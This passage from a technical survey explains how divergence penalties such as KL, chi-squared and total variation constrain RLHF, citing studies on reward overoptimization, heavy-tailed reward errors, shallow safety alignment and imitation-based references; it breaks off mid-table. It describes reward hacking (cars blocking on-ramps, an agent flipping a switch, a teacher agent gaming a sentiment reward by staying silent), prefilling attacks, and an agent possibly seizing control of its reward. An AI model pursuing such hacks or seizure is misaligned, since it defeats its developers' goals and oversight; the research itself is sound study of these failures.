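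Forward KL can express the same preference as reverse KL while taking less probability from the rejected answer, B. To express the 60:40 preference at β = 0.1, the slopes for A and B must differ by 4.05. Reverse KL has a logarithmic slope, so the ratio of A's probability to B's must increase 58-fold. Forward KL has the slope −1/t, where t is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability, and this slope falls rapidly as the answer becomes rarer. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the slopes differ by 4.05 when A is 1.8 times as likely as before and B keeps 22% of its old probability.

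Wang and colleagues found the corresponding trade-off in their experiments. Reverse KL produced the answers that aligned best with preferences but were the least diverse. Other divergences increased diversity at the expense of some alignment.

Sun and colleagues made the replacement in PPO instead. They trained LLaMA 7B, another Meta model, and compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Other language models acted as judges. Before reinforcement learning the model won 37.0% of the comparisons. Three runs with each penalty, at β = 0.02, gave these averages:

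| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL, plain estimate | 46.7% |
| Squared log ratio | 47.1% |
| Reverse KL, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Reverse KL, estimate that is never negative | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |

Jensen–Shannon beat the plain KL estimate by 3.1 percentage points. But two estimates of the same reverse KL, both correct on average, differed by 2.3 points, so much of the apparent effect of changing the distance could come from noise in the estimate. An obvious explanation for the middling result without a penalty is that Sun and colleagues trained only about 0.2% of the parameters to save memory, which itself limits how much the model can change. They lacked the hardware to test whether the penalty matters more when all parameters are trained.

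### Fitting a target instead of penalising change

Go and colleagues' method, f-DPG, uses an f-divergence to fit a target the developer has already fixed, not to penalise change from the reference model. Ordinary RLHF uses reverse KL for both purposes. As the derivation above shows, the penalty KL(new‖ref) defines the target, and training minimises KL(new‖target).

f-DPG works by giving each answer that the model writes a score of −f′(new/target) and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning. Under TV the score is +½ if the answer is still too rare and −½ if it is too common. Under a KL with the target first, the score is target/new, which can be enormous for an answer that the model hardly ever writes. Under a KL with the model first, the score is minus infinity for any answer that the target forbids. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes, because its score grows only logarithmically for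 rare answers and never falls below −log 2.

Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks with eight measures of quality. The tasks included making a model use certain words, balancing the genders of the people it mentions, keeping summaries faithful to their sources and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best in every case, but Jensen–Shannon often gave the best balance between meeting the goal and keeping the output diverse. Training with Jensen–Shannon frequently reached a lower KL with the target first than training with that KL itself. The differences persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

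A method trained to minimise one divergence can be beaten on that divergence only if training stops short of the optimum. This result therefore reflects which divergence is easiest to minimise from samples, and gives no reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon as a definition of small change. Jensen–Shannon may have come first in both this study and the PPO experiment for the same reason, since limiting extreme scores makes training steadier.

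### How reward errors pass into the model

Wu and colleagues analyze penalties based on general f-divergences when the developer keeps collecting human comparisons during training. They measure regret, the total amount by which the models used so far have fallen short of the best achievable value of reward minus penalty. The regret of their method after T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, whichever divergence the developer uses, again except for TV and plain chi-squared.

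The divergence affects the constant in front of log T, which depends on how strongly an error in the estimated reward changes the model. If the reward for an answer is too high by a small amount ε, the logarithm of its probability rises by about

(ε/β) · 1/(t · f″(t))

before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Here t is new/ref for that answer, and f″ is the rate at which the slope of f changes. For reverse KL the last factor is always 1. For forward KL it equals t, so an answer that training has already made more likely is also more sensitive to further errors. For a mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared it is 1/(1 + 2t). When an answer has doubled in probability, the three factors are 1, 2 and 0.2.

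The theory therefore gives the mixture a better guarantee than reverse KL, and forward KL a worse one. In simulations with ten possible answers, the mixture also came closer to its optimum than reverse KL. But Wu and colleagues score each method by its own objective, including the penalty, so these comparisons are weaker evidence for the mixture than they seem. A stronger penalty leaves the model less room to fall short of the optimum, so a small shortfall does not imply a higher true reward. Wu and colleagues did not test the theory on a language model.

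### Why safety training changes the first few tokens

KL adds up across tokens, so the total does not depend on where in the answer the change occurs. In 2025 Qi and colleagues measured the KL between safety-trained models and their original versions token by token and found it concentrated in the first few tokens, with almost none further on. This leaves the models open to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

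Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the optimal response to the training objective, so better optimisation would not fix it. Young tracks the expected harm of an answer as the model writes it. Each token moves this expectation up or down, and the average squared change at a position is that position's "harm information". The sum of harm information over all positions equals the variance of harm across whole answers.

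The training signal at a position is the covariance between the expected harm after the token there and the direction of parameter change that would make that token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero. So once the opening has determined whether an answer is harmful, later positions contribute nothing to training. Young also shows that, when the weight on harm is small, the KL at each position is at most proportional to the harm information at that position.

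Suppose the reference model opens with "Sure" or "Sorry" with equal probability, and the scorer counts an answer as harmful if and only if it opens with "Sure". If the training objective subtracts 5 for a harmful answer and 1 for each unit of KL, the optimal model opens with "Sure" 0.7% of the time. Its KL from the reference model is 0.65, all of which comes from the first token. After "Sure", the two models have identical probabilities, so an attacker who supplies that word gets the same continuations, with the same probabilities, as from the reference model.

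Replacing reverse KL with forward KL or chi-squared would not help, as long as some harmful answers keep a positive probability. Under all three, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability depends only on its score. Answers that open with "Sure" all have the same score here, so their probabilities shrink by the same factor and their proportions do not change.

The penalty does not prevent a deeper change either. It is averaged over text that the new model writes, and the new model writes "Sure" only 0.7% of the time. Teaching it to recover after that word, at a KL of 2 for the token where it does so, would add only 0.014 to the penalty. But recovering does not raise the score, so there is no gain to offset even this small increase. A developer who looks only at the total, or at the average per token (0.003 for an answer of 200 tokens), cannot tell a change to the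 first word from a slight change throughout.

Real training is less clear-cut than the theorem. Scorers read the whole answer, and an answer that begins badly can still turn into a refusal. A language model also uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the first tokens can change its predictions for later ones. Young stresses that the result identifies where in an answer training pushes the model to change, but does not by itself show how the model behaves at later positions.

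As a remedy, Young proposes a further penalty, applied to openings that an attacker might supply, whenever the model fails to break off with a word such as "Sorry". Once the opening has determined the harm, this penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of breaking off. If the reference model would break off 1% of the time, a penalty of weight 5 raises that to 60%, with a KL of about 2.1 for that token. The weight can also decline with position, which keeps the total KL down but weakens the protection. If it shrinks by 10% per token, the chance of breaking off at the twentieth token is only 1.9%. Young has not tested the penalty on a model, and notes that breaking off halfway is sometimes worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

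## Guarding against rare, large errors in the reward

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the model gets worse at what its designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a case from a traffic simulator. The designers want short journeys for everyone, but they reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. After training, these cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves faster and the average rises, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

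Developers penalise distance from the reference model to prevent this, on the theory that the proxy is reliable for the sort of output the reference model produces. In the household-chemicals example, the wrongly scored answer made up 5% of the reference model's output. Other wrongly scored outputs may be so rare that they never appear in any test, and their scores could be wrong by a very large amount.

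### How far a developer can push a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used reverse KL to measure how hard training had optimised a proxy. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxies on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, and u and v for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

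best-of-n: d · (u − v · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (u − v · log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

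Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting either reward, while a targeted change could alter its behaviour substantially and add little KL.

The amount of human feedback also limits how much KL is worth spending. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can raise the true reward by more than

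σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, further change cannot raise this ceiling. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 to the useful KL. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

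The square root in this bound comes from the normal distribution, whose extreme values are very rare. If extreme errors are more common, a KL budget may not limit the proxy reward at all.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A simple example is a power law, in which the probability that the reward model overrates an output by more than t is

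t^(−a)

Suppose a new model moves probability δ onto the outputs above t, raising them all by the same factor. They had probability t^(−a) before, so that factor is δ · t^a. The change adds roughly δ · t or more to the mean proxy reward, and its reverse KL is about

δ · log(δ · t^a)

Now let δ = 1/√t. As t increases, the added reward is at least about √t and grows without limit, while the KL is about (a − ½) · log(t)/√t and shrinks to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that such edits exist for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, so for any KL budget above zero and any reward target, some model meets both.

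With a = 3, the edits look like this:

| t | Probability moved | Reward added, at least about | Reverse KL | Forward KL and TV | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ |

Reverse KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, so the penalty per unit of probability only doubles when an output becomes 10²⁰ times as likely instead of 10¹⁰ times.

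If the true reward has a light tail, meaning one that falls at least as fast as some exponential, then a KL near zero keeps the mean true reward close to the reference model's. The developer sees an enormous proxy reward and a tiny KL, but the model is no better than before. The title *Catastrophic Goodhart* refers to this wasted training. The same mathematics applies to losses, so if the harm from rare outputs has a heavy tail, a model can have a tiny KL from the reference model and still do far more harm on average.

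Training may not find these edits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that, under a fixed penalty, the KL and the reward are more likely to grow together. It identifies a greater risk when developers cap the KL or keep adjusting the penalty to hit a target KL. At a fixed KL, the model can still raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme. Once the score is very high, giving up some quality in ordinary answers lowers it less than hacking less often would.

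Light tails are not sufficient for safety either, because the error may depend on the true reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But a reward model could score the best and worst answers correctly and make errors only on middling ones. If those errors are large enough, almost all of the highest scores go to middling answers, and selecting for high scores gains nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that a dependence of this kind explains the falling curves that Gao and colleagues observed.

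### The tails of two reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a chat model from Meta. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, so their tails were light. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens also had light tails.

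Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the study also used an automated search to look for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would result in a KL of about 13, yet it would raise the mean reward by only 0.026. A heavy-tailed reward would have allowed a much larger increase for the same KL.

These results suggest that KL penalties did not face this problem with the reward models of 2024. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward does not prove that its errors are light-tailed. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the theory still applies in practice if that maximum is extremely high.

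### What a chi-squared budget rules out

For any edit,

rise in mean reward = Σ ref(y) · (new(y)/ref(y) − 1) · (reward(y) − mean reward)

where the mean is the reference model's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an average of products by the average squares of the factors, then gives

rise in mean reward ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the reward)

The variance is also taken under the reference model. For a power law, it is finite when a exceeds 2, which limits the rise. With a = 3 and a minimum reward of 1, the variance is 0.75, and a chi-squared budget of 0.1 allows a rise of at most 0.27. With a = 1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same budget allows a rise of about 32 using outputs with rewards above 10⁸, and more using rarer ones.

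Similar arguments for the other distances show which rewards a fixed budget can keep in check:

| Distance with a budget | The proxy gain has a limit if |
|---|---|
| TV, forward KL | the reward has a maximum |
| Reverse KL | the reward's upper tail is light |
| Chi-squared | the reward has a finite variance |
| Largest ratio | the reward has a finite mean |

Under TV or forward KL, moving 1% of probability onto an output adds about 0.01 to the distance, however rare the output was. So if the reward is unbounded, the possible gain is too, even if the reward's tail is light.

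A developer can also clip the reward to a range instead of changing the distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that this would be a problem for an agent that trades stocks, because its true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### A lower bound on the true reward

A limit on the proxy reward does not show that training improves anything. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a definition of a reasonable proxy and derive a result that does show improvement. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference model produces. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference model's.

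This definition allows very large errors on rare outputs. An error of 10,000 on one output in a trillion adds only 0.0001 to the variance of the proxy, so it barely affects the correlation. In the traffic simulator, high average speed correlates with short journeys as long as people drive normally.

If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their means, the proxy splits into two parts:

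proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · remainder

The remainder has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a new model can raise the mean of the remainder by at most √chi-squared. Any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared)) / r

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of chi-squared. A higher correlation calls for a weaker penalty.

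The bound guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is positive, which is a demanding condition. The proxy gain cannot exceed √chi-squared. With a correlation of 0.5, it has to reach at least 87% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement, and with a correlation of 0.9 it has to reach 44%. A developer also has to estimate the correlation without observing the true reward. The penalty still provides a way to avoid hacking, since leaving the reference model unchanged always satisfies the bound.

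### Comparing states as well as actions

The chi-squared divergence in this bound compares the two models' occupancy measures. A model's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps usually counting for less. The standard KL penalty compares only the actions the two models would take in the states the new model reaches.

The difference matters when small changes in action accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller for diabetes patients, whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that exploits this reward gives slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step, so their actions look similar. Over time, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, into states the reference controller rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that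 almost no penalty on actions alone can give a bound like theirs.

The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, because the model does not influence which prompt it gets. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect what it sees later.

It is easy to compute how likely each model is to take an action, but not how often it visits a state. So Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states the new model visits from those the reference model visits, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two models' visit frequencies.

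They tested the penalties in five environments: the traffic simulator, a simulation of pandemic restrictions, the insulin controller, RLHF, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. Each setting had five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best penalty coefficient, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

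| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
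| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst hacking. For glucose, the improvement from −73.4 to −47.6 came almost entirely from including states, since KL on states and actions already reached −48.9. The choice of formula mattered more for the tomatoes, where chi-squared on states and actions scored 9.17 and KL scored 6.86. In the pandemic simulation, though, the best penalty was KL on states alone, which scored −10.24.

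In RLHF, the only one of the five that involves a language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13. The standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, so the results from five seeds don't establish that chi-squared is better. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

Choosing the best coefficient for each penalty also makes them all look better than they would in practice, because that choice requires knowing the true reward. Chi-squared has a practical advantage here because it tended to work well over a wider range of coefficients.

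### Chi-squared without a reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO. Since DPO does not work with plain chi-squared, they use a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL, the same kind that did well in Wu and colleagues' analysis. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO computes an answer's implied reward as β · log(new/ref), χPO uses

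β · (new/ref + log(new/ref))

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal model makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the original model. Under reverse KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues justify chi-squared by what it implies about the reward model's accuracy. People compare answers written by the reference model, so the reward model learns to be accurate on those. Its average error on the new model's answers is at most about

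√((1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error on the reference model's answers)

A small chi-squared therefore means that the reward model is still reliable for the new model, which a small KL does not guarantee.

One of their examples shows the effect. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and a bad answer, worth 0, with probability 0.5% each. Its remaining answers are also worth 0. With 100 comparisons there is a 13% chance that neither of the two rare answers appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their scores. The results when it does are:

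| Penalty | Share of the bad answer | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.22 | 8% | 0.42 |
| χPO mixture, β = 0.1 | 3% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, the model trained with reverse KL is worse than the reference model. Much of the difference disappears at β = 0.22, which is about the best value for reverse KL in this case, but a developer who does not know about the swapped scores cannot find that value. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated example in which the KL penalty fails at every β.

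Their guarantee assumes that rewards have a known maximum, so it covers errors on answers missing from the data but not unbounded, heavy-tailed errors. Viano and colleagues found that adding chi-squared improved their theoretical guarantee but could make their algorithm numerically unstable. One likely cause is that the ratio new/ref can become enormous for a long answer, while its logarithm stays manageable.

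### Capping the ratio

Taylor's quantilizers sample only from the top share q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy reward. This caps the largest ratio between the quantilizer's probability for an action and the base distribution's at 1/q, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and might crash it by accident. If imitating ordinary traders would cause an expected loss of $1 per decision from crashes, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause an expected loss of at most $10, however profitable a crash looked under the proxy.

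This protection requires only a finite mean, not a finite variance. For the power law with a = 3, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the mean proxy reward from 1.5 to 3.2 at a reverse KL of 2.3. Without the cap, the same KL budget would allow the mean proxy reward to rise without limit. The cap is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe, since it still allows harm to reach a multiple of the base distribution's level.

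Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. It can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's original probability. Best-of-1,000 can therefore make an answer at most 1,000 times as likely, at a KL of about 5.9. A model trained by reinforcement learning to the same KL has no such cap, so the two can differ greatly in their exposure to rare errors.

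### When no penalty weight works

Any distance penalty works only if harmful changes are more distant, relative to the reward they offer, than useful ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that this condition often doesn't hold.

They compare a safe reference policy, an improved policy trained on the true reward, and a hacking policy trained on the proxy. A penalty weight works if the improved policy scores higher than the other two on proxy reward minus weighted distance from the reference. When the hack earns more proxy reward than the improvement, such a weight exists only if the improvement gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does. Suppose the improvement gains 4 points at a distance of 1 and the hack gains 20 points at a distance of 3. The improvement outscores the hack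 only if the weight is above 8, but it outscores the reference only if the weight is below 4, so no weight works. If the hack were at a distance of 6 instead, any weight between 3.2 and 4 would work.

Opryshko and colleagues checked this in four small grid environments with ten seeds each, measuring distance between occupancy measures. They used two kinds of random policy. Soft policies chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, while mostly greedy policies usually took the best action but occasionally a random one. The table shows how often a working weight existed.

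| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked for any seed. The agent should collect diamonds, but flipping a switch raises the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10, so the hack yields a very large reward relative to its distance. Switching from KL to chi-squared did not help.

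Their alternative, which does not use distance from a reference policy, simulates training with and without a surprising experience before the agent learns from it. It discards the experience if including it would lower the return that the agent currently expects. This performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on simulated robots.

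The test of penalty weights only ranks three fixed policies. Training a policy with a penalty might produce a fourth that captures part of the improvement without the hack. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 in their own tomato-watering environment, starting from a different reference policy.

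## Staying close to a model that only imitates trusted people

A penalty for change protects people only if the reference model is safe to stay close to. A language model learns by predicting human writing, and its predictions may be untrustworthy even if the writers are trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study reinforcement learning that stays close to such an imitator. The failure they describe can occur without the enormous reward errors of the previous section, since all rewards in their theory lie between 0 and 1.

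### Two short distances and an infinite one

Suppose people asked to tidy a folder never delete its contents, but an imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%. KL(people‖imitator) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If the new model is identical to the imitator, its reverse KL from the imitator, KL(new‖imitator), is zero. Yet KL(new‖people) is infinite, because the new model sometimes deletes the folder's contents, which people never do.

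An ordinary distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. KL does not obey it. Cohen and colleagues show that the new model and the trusted people can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator in KL while KL(new‖people) is infinite. We should not expect training on human text to prevent this, because it minimises KL(people‖imitator), which hardly penalises an imitator for sometimes doing things people would not do.

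TV obeys the triangle inequality, but it counts a new 1% chance of deletion as a change of only 0.01. The logarithm of the largest ratio also obeys it, but doesn't help here because the ratio between the imitator and the people is already infinite.

### Why a careful imitator leaves the door open

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a method no computer can run exactly. It assigns every computer program that could predict people's actions a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule using people's observed actions, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

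If E is an event that has never happened and has a short description, each program in the mixture has a hybrid version that behaves like the original until E happens and pursues maximum reward afterwards. The hybrid needs Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward and a search for a good policy, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change the ratio of their weights.

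When E does happen, the hybrids together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all now behave in the same way. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward maximiser would give it. So a new model can switch to near-optimal reward at a reverse KL of at most

Δ · log 2 ≈ 0.69Δ

for the rest of its existence. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), whether the model goes on to take a thousand actions or a billion. The cost comes early because the first few reward-maximising actions are evidence for the hybrids. After that, the imitator itself predicts more of the same.

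The new model can also copy the imitator until E happens, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole KL budget for afterward.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some of the events used in the proof could be very far in the future, but other simple events are nearer. For example, the next step whose number is a power of two arrives by the time the agent's age has doubled. After a trillion steps, that step can be described by an exponent of about 40, which takes only a few bits.

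One part of Δ does grow with the length of the history, because the search needs a number that depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. If that probability is 2^(−N), specifying the number precisely enough for a policy within 1% of the optimum takes about 7 binary digits plus an exponent of roughly log₂ N bits. For N equal to a trillion, the exponent takes about 40 bits, so this part is small too.

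A limit on KL divergence that is too low to make the switch certain still allows some chance of it. If certainty requires 69 nats and the limit is 10, the new model can copy the imitator 86% of the time and switch the other 14%. A cap on the largest ratio between the new model's probabilities and the imitator's is far stricter. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2^(−100), a cap of one million keeps the new model's probability of switching below 10^(−24). But over a lifetime of actions, such a cap would also block many useful changes, because small increases in probability multiply.

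The theorem shows that a policy can get near-maximal reward while diverging little from the imitative model, but it doesn't show whether training would find such a policy. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since a capable agent acting in the real world might get the most reward by seizing control of the process that issues it.

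### Total variation with a perfect reference

Cohen and colleagues also argue that TV is a much worse choice of distance than KL. They prove that under a limit on TV distance from the reference, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the reference is the trusted people themselves.

The reasoning is the same as in the household-chemicals example, where all the moved probability went to the top-scored answer. If some other action had become more likely, the model could shift some of that added probability to a reward-maximising action, which would raise the reward without raising the TV. When the top-scored action is the one the developer fears, a TV limit of 1% can allow a 1% chance of it, even if no trusted person would ever take it.

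If the reverse KL from the reference is finite, anything impossible under the reference stays impossible. For rare events, the advantage over total variation (TV) is smaller and depends on the budget. If a perfect reference gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, that probability can rise to 0.16% under a KL budget of 0.01, 1% under a TV budget of 0.01, and 76% under a KL budget of 10.

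Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so the infinite barrier seldom applies to them. A TV budget does limit how much the probability of any disaster can rise, but this is useful only if the budget is tiny, and over long texts a tiny budget allows almost no improvement on the imitative model.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test part of the theory, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's reference model. A small program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

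The experimenters first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a coefficient that worked. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became irrelevant, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never began to learn. They therefore built a hard limit on KL into the agent, which could choose how much of its remaining budget to use on each token. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats per episode and four had 10. They discarded one of the four because the agent had learned much less than in the others.

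The agents learned to say nothing as the teacher, because that tends to get an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used enough at the start to establish this pattern. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the agent used nearly all of it in the same way, with moderate success.

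GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If an agent always does something that people do in only one of 22,000 conversations, its KL divergence from those people is 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from the people than from the model imitating them. Their conclusion depends on a guess about Mixtral's training data, and the calculation is exact only for an agent that always falls silent.

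The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeking agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's, with only a small initial penalty. It does not show that the best policies for reward are generally simple, since Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. They also thought the models and training of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

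### Budgets for a token and for a whole conversation

Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent as before at 10 nats, and they became more frequent at 20 nats, because a longer conversation has more of it left after the switch. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

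KL adds up across tokens, so a limit of δ at every token allows a whole message a KL of up to δ times the maximum length, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows. At δ = 0.001, a 20,000-token message could reach a KL of 20 nats, the larger of the two budgets in the silence experiment. The first RLHF recipe for language models aimed for a chosen KL, raising or lowering β by up to 2% per update until the KL reached that target, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

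Useful training, like harmful training, can concentrate its changes in a small share of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The next-token predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in another, and the changes were largest near the start of answers. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, while inserting a similarly small share of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed it.

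On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested measuring KL at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of a whole text. A conversation full of silence might look far stranger in summary than token by token. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether summaries of bad behaviour are less probable.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced for another purpose. The imitator ranks its models of the trusted person from highest to lowest weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities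 usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

Here is an example with α = 0.05:

| | Weight | Reply | Wait | Delete files | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .60 | .70 | .30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | .30 | .60 | .40 | 0 | – |
| Model 3 | .09 | .65 | .34 | .01 | – |
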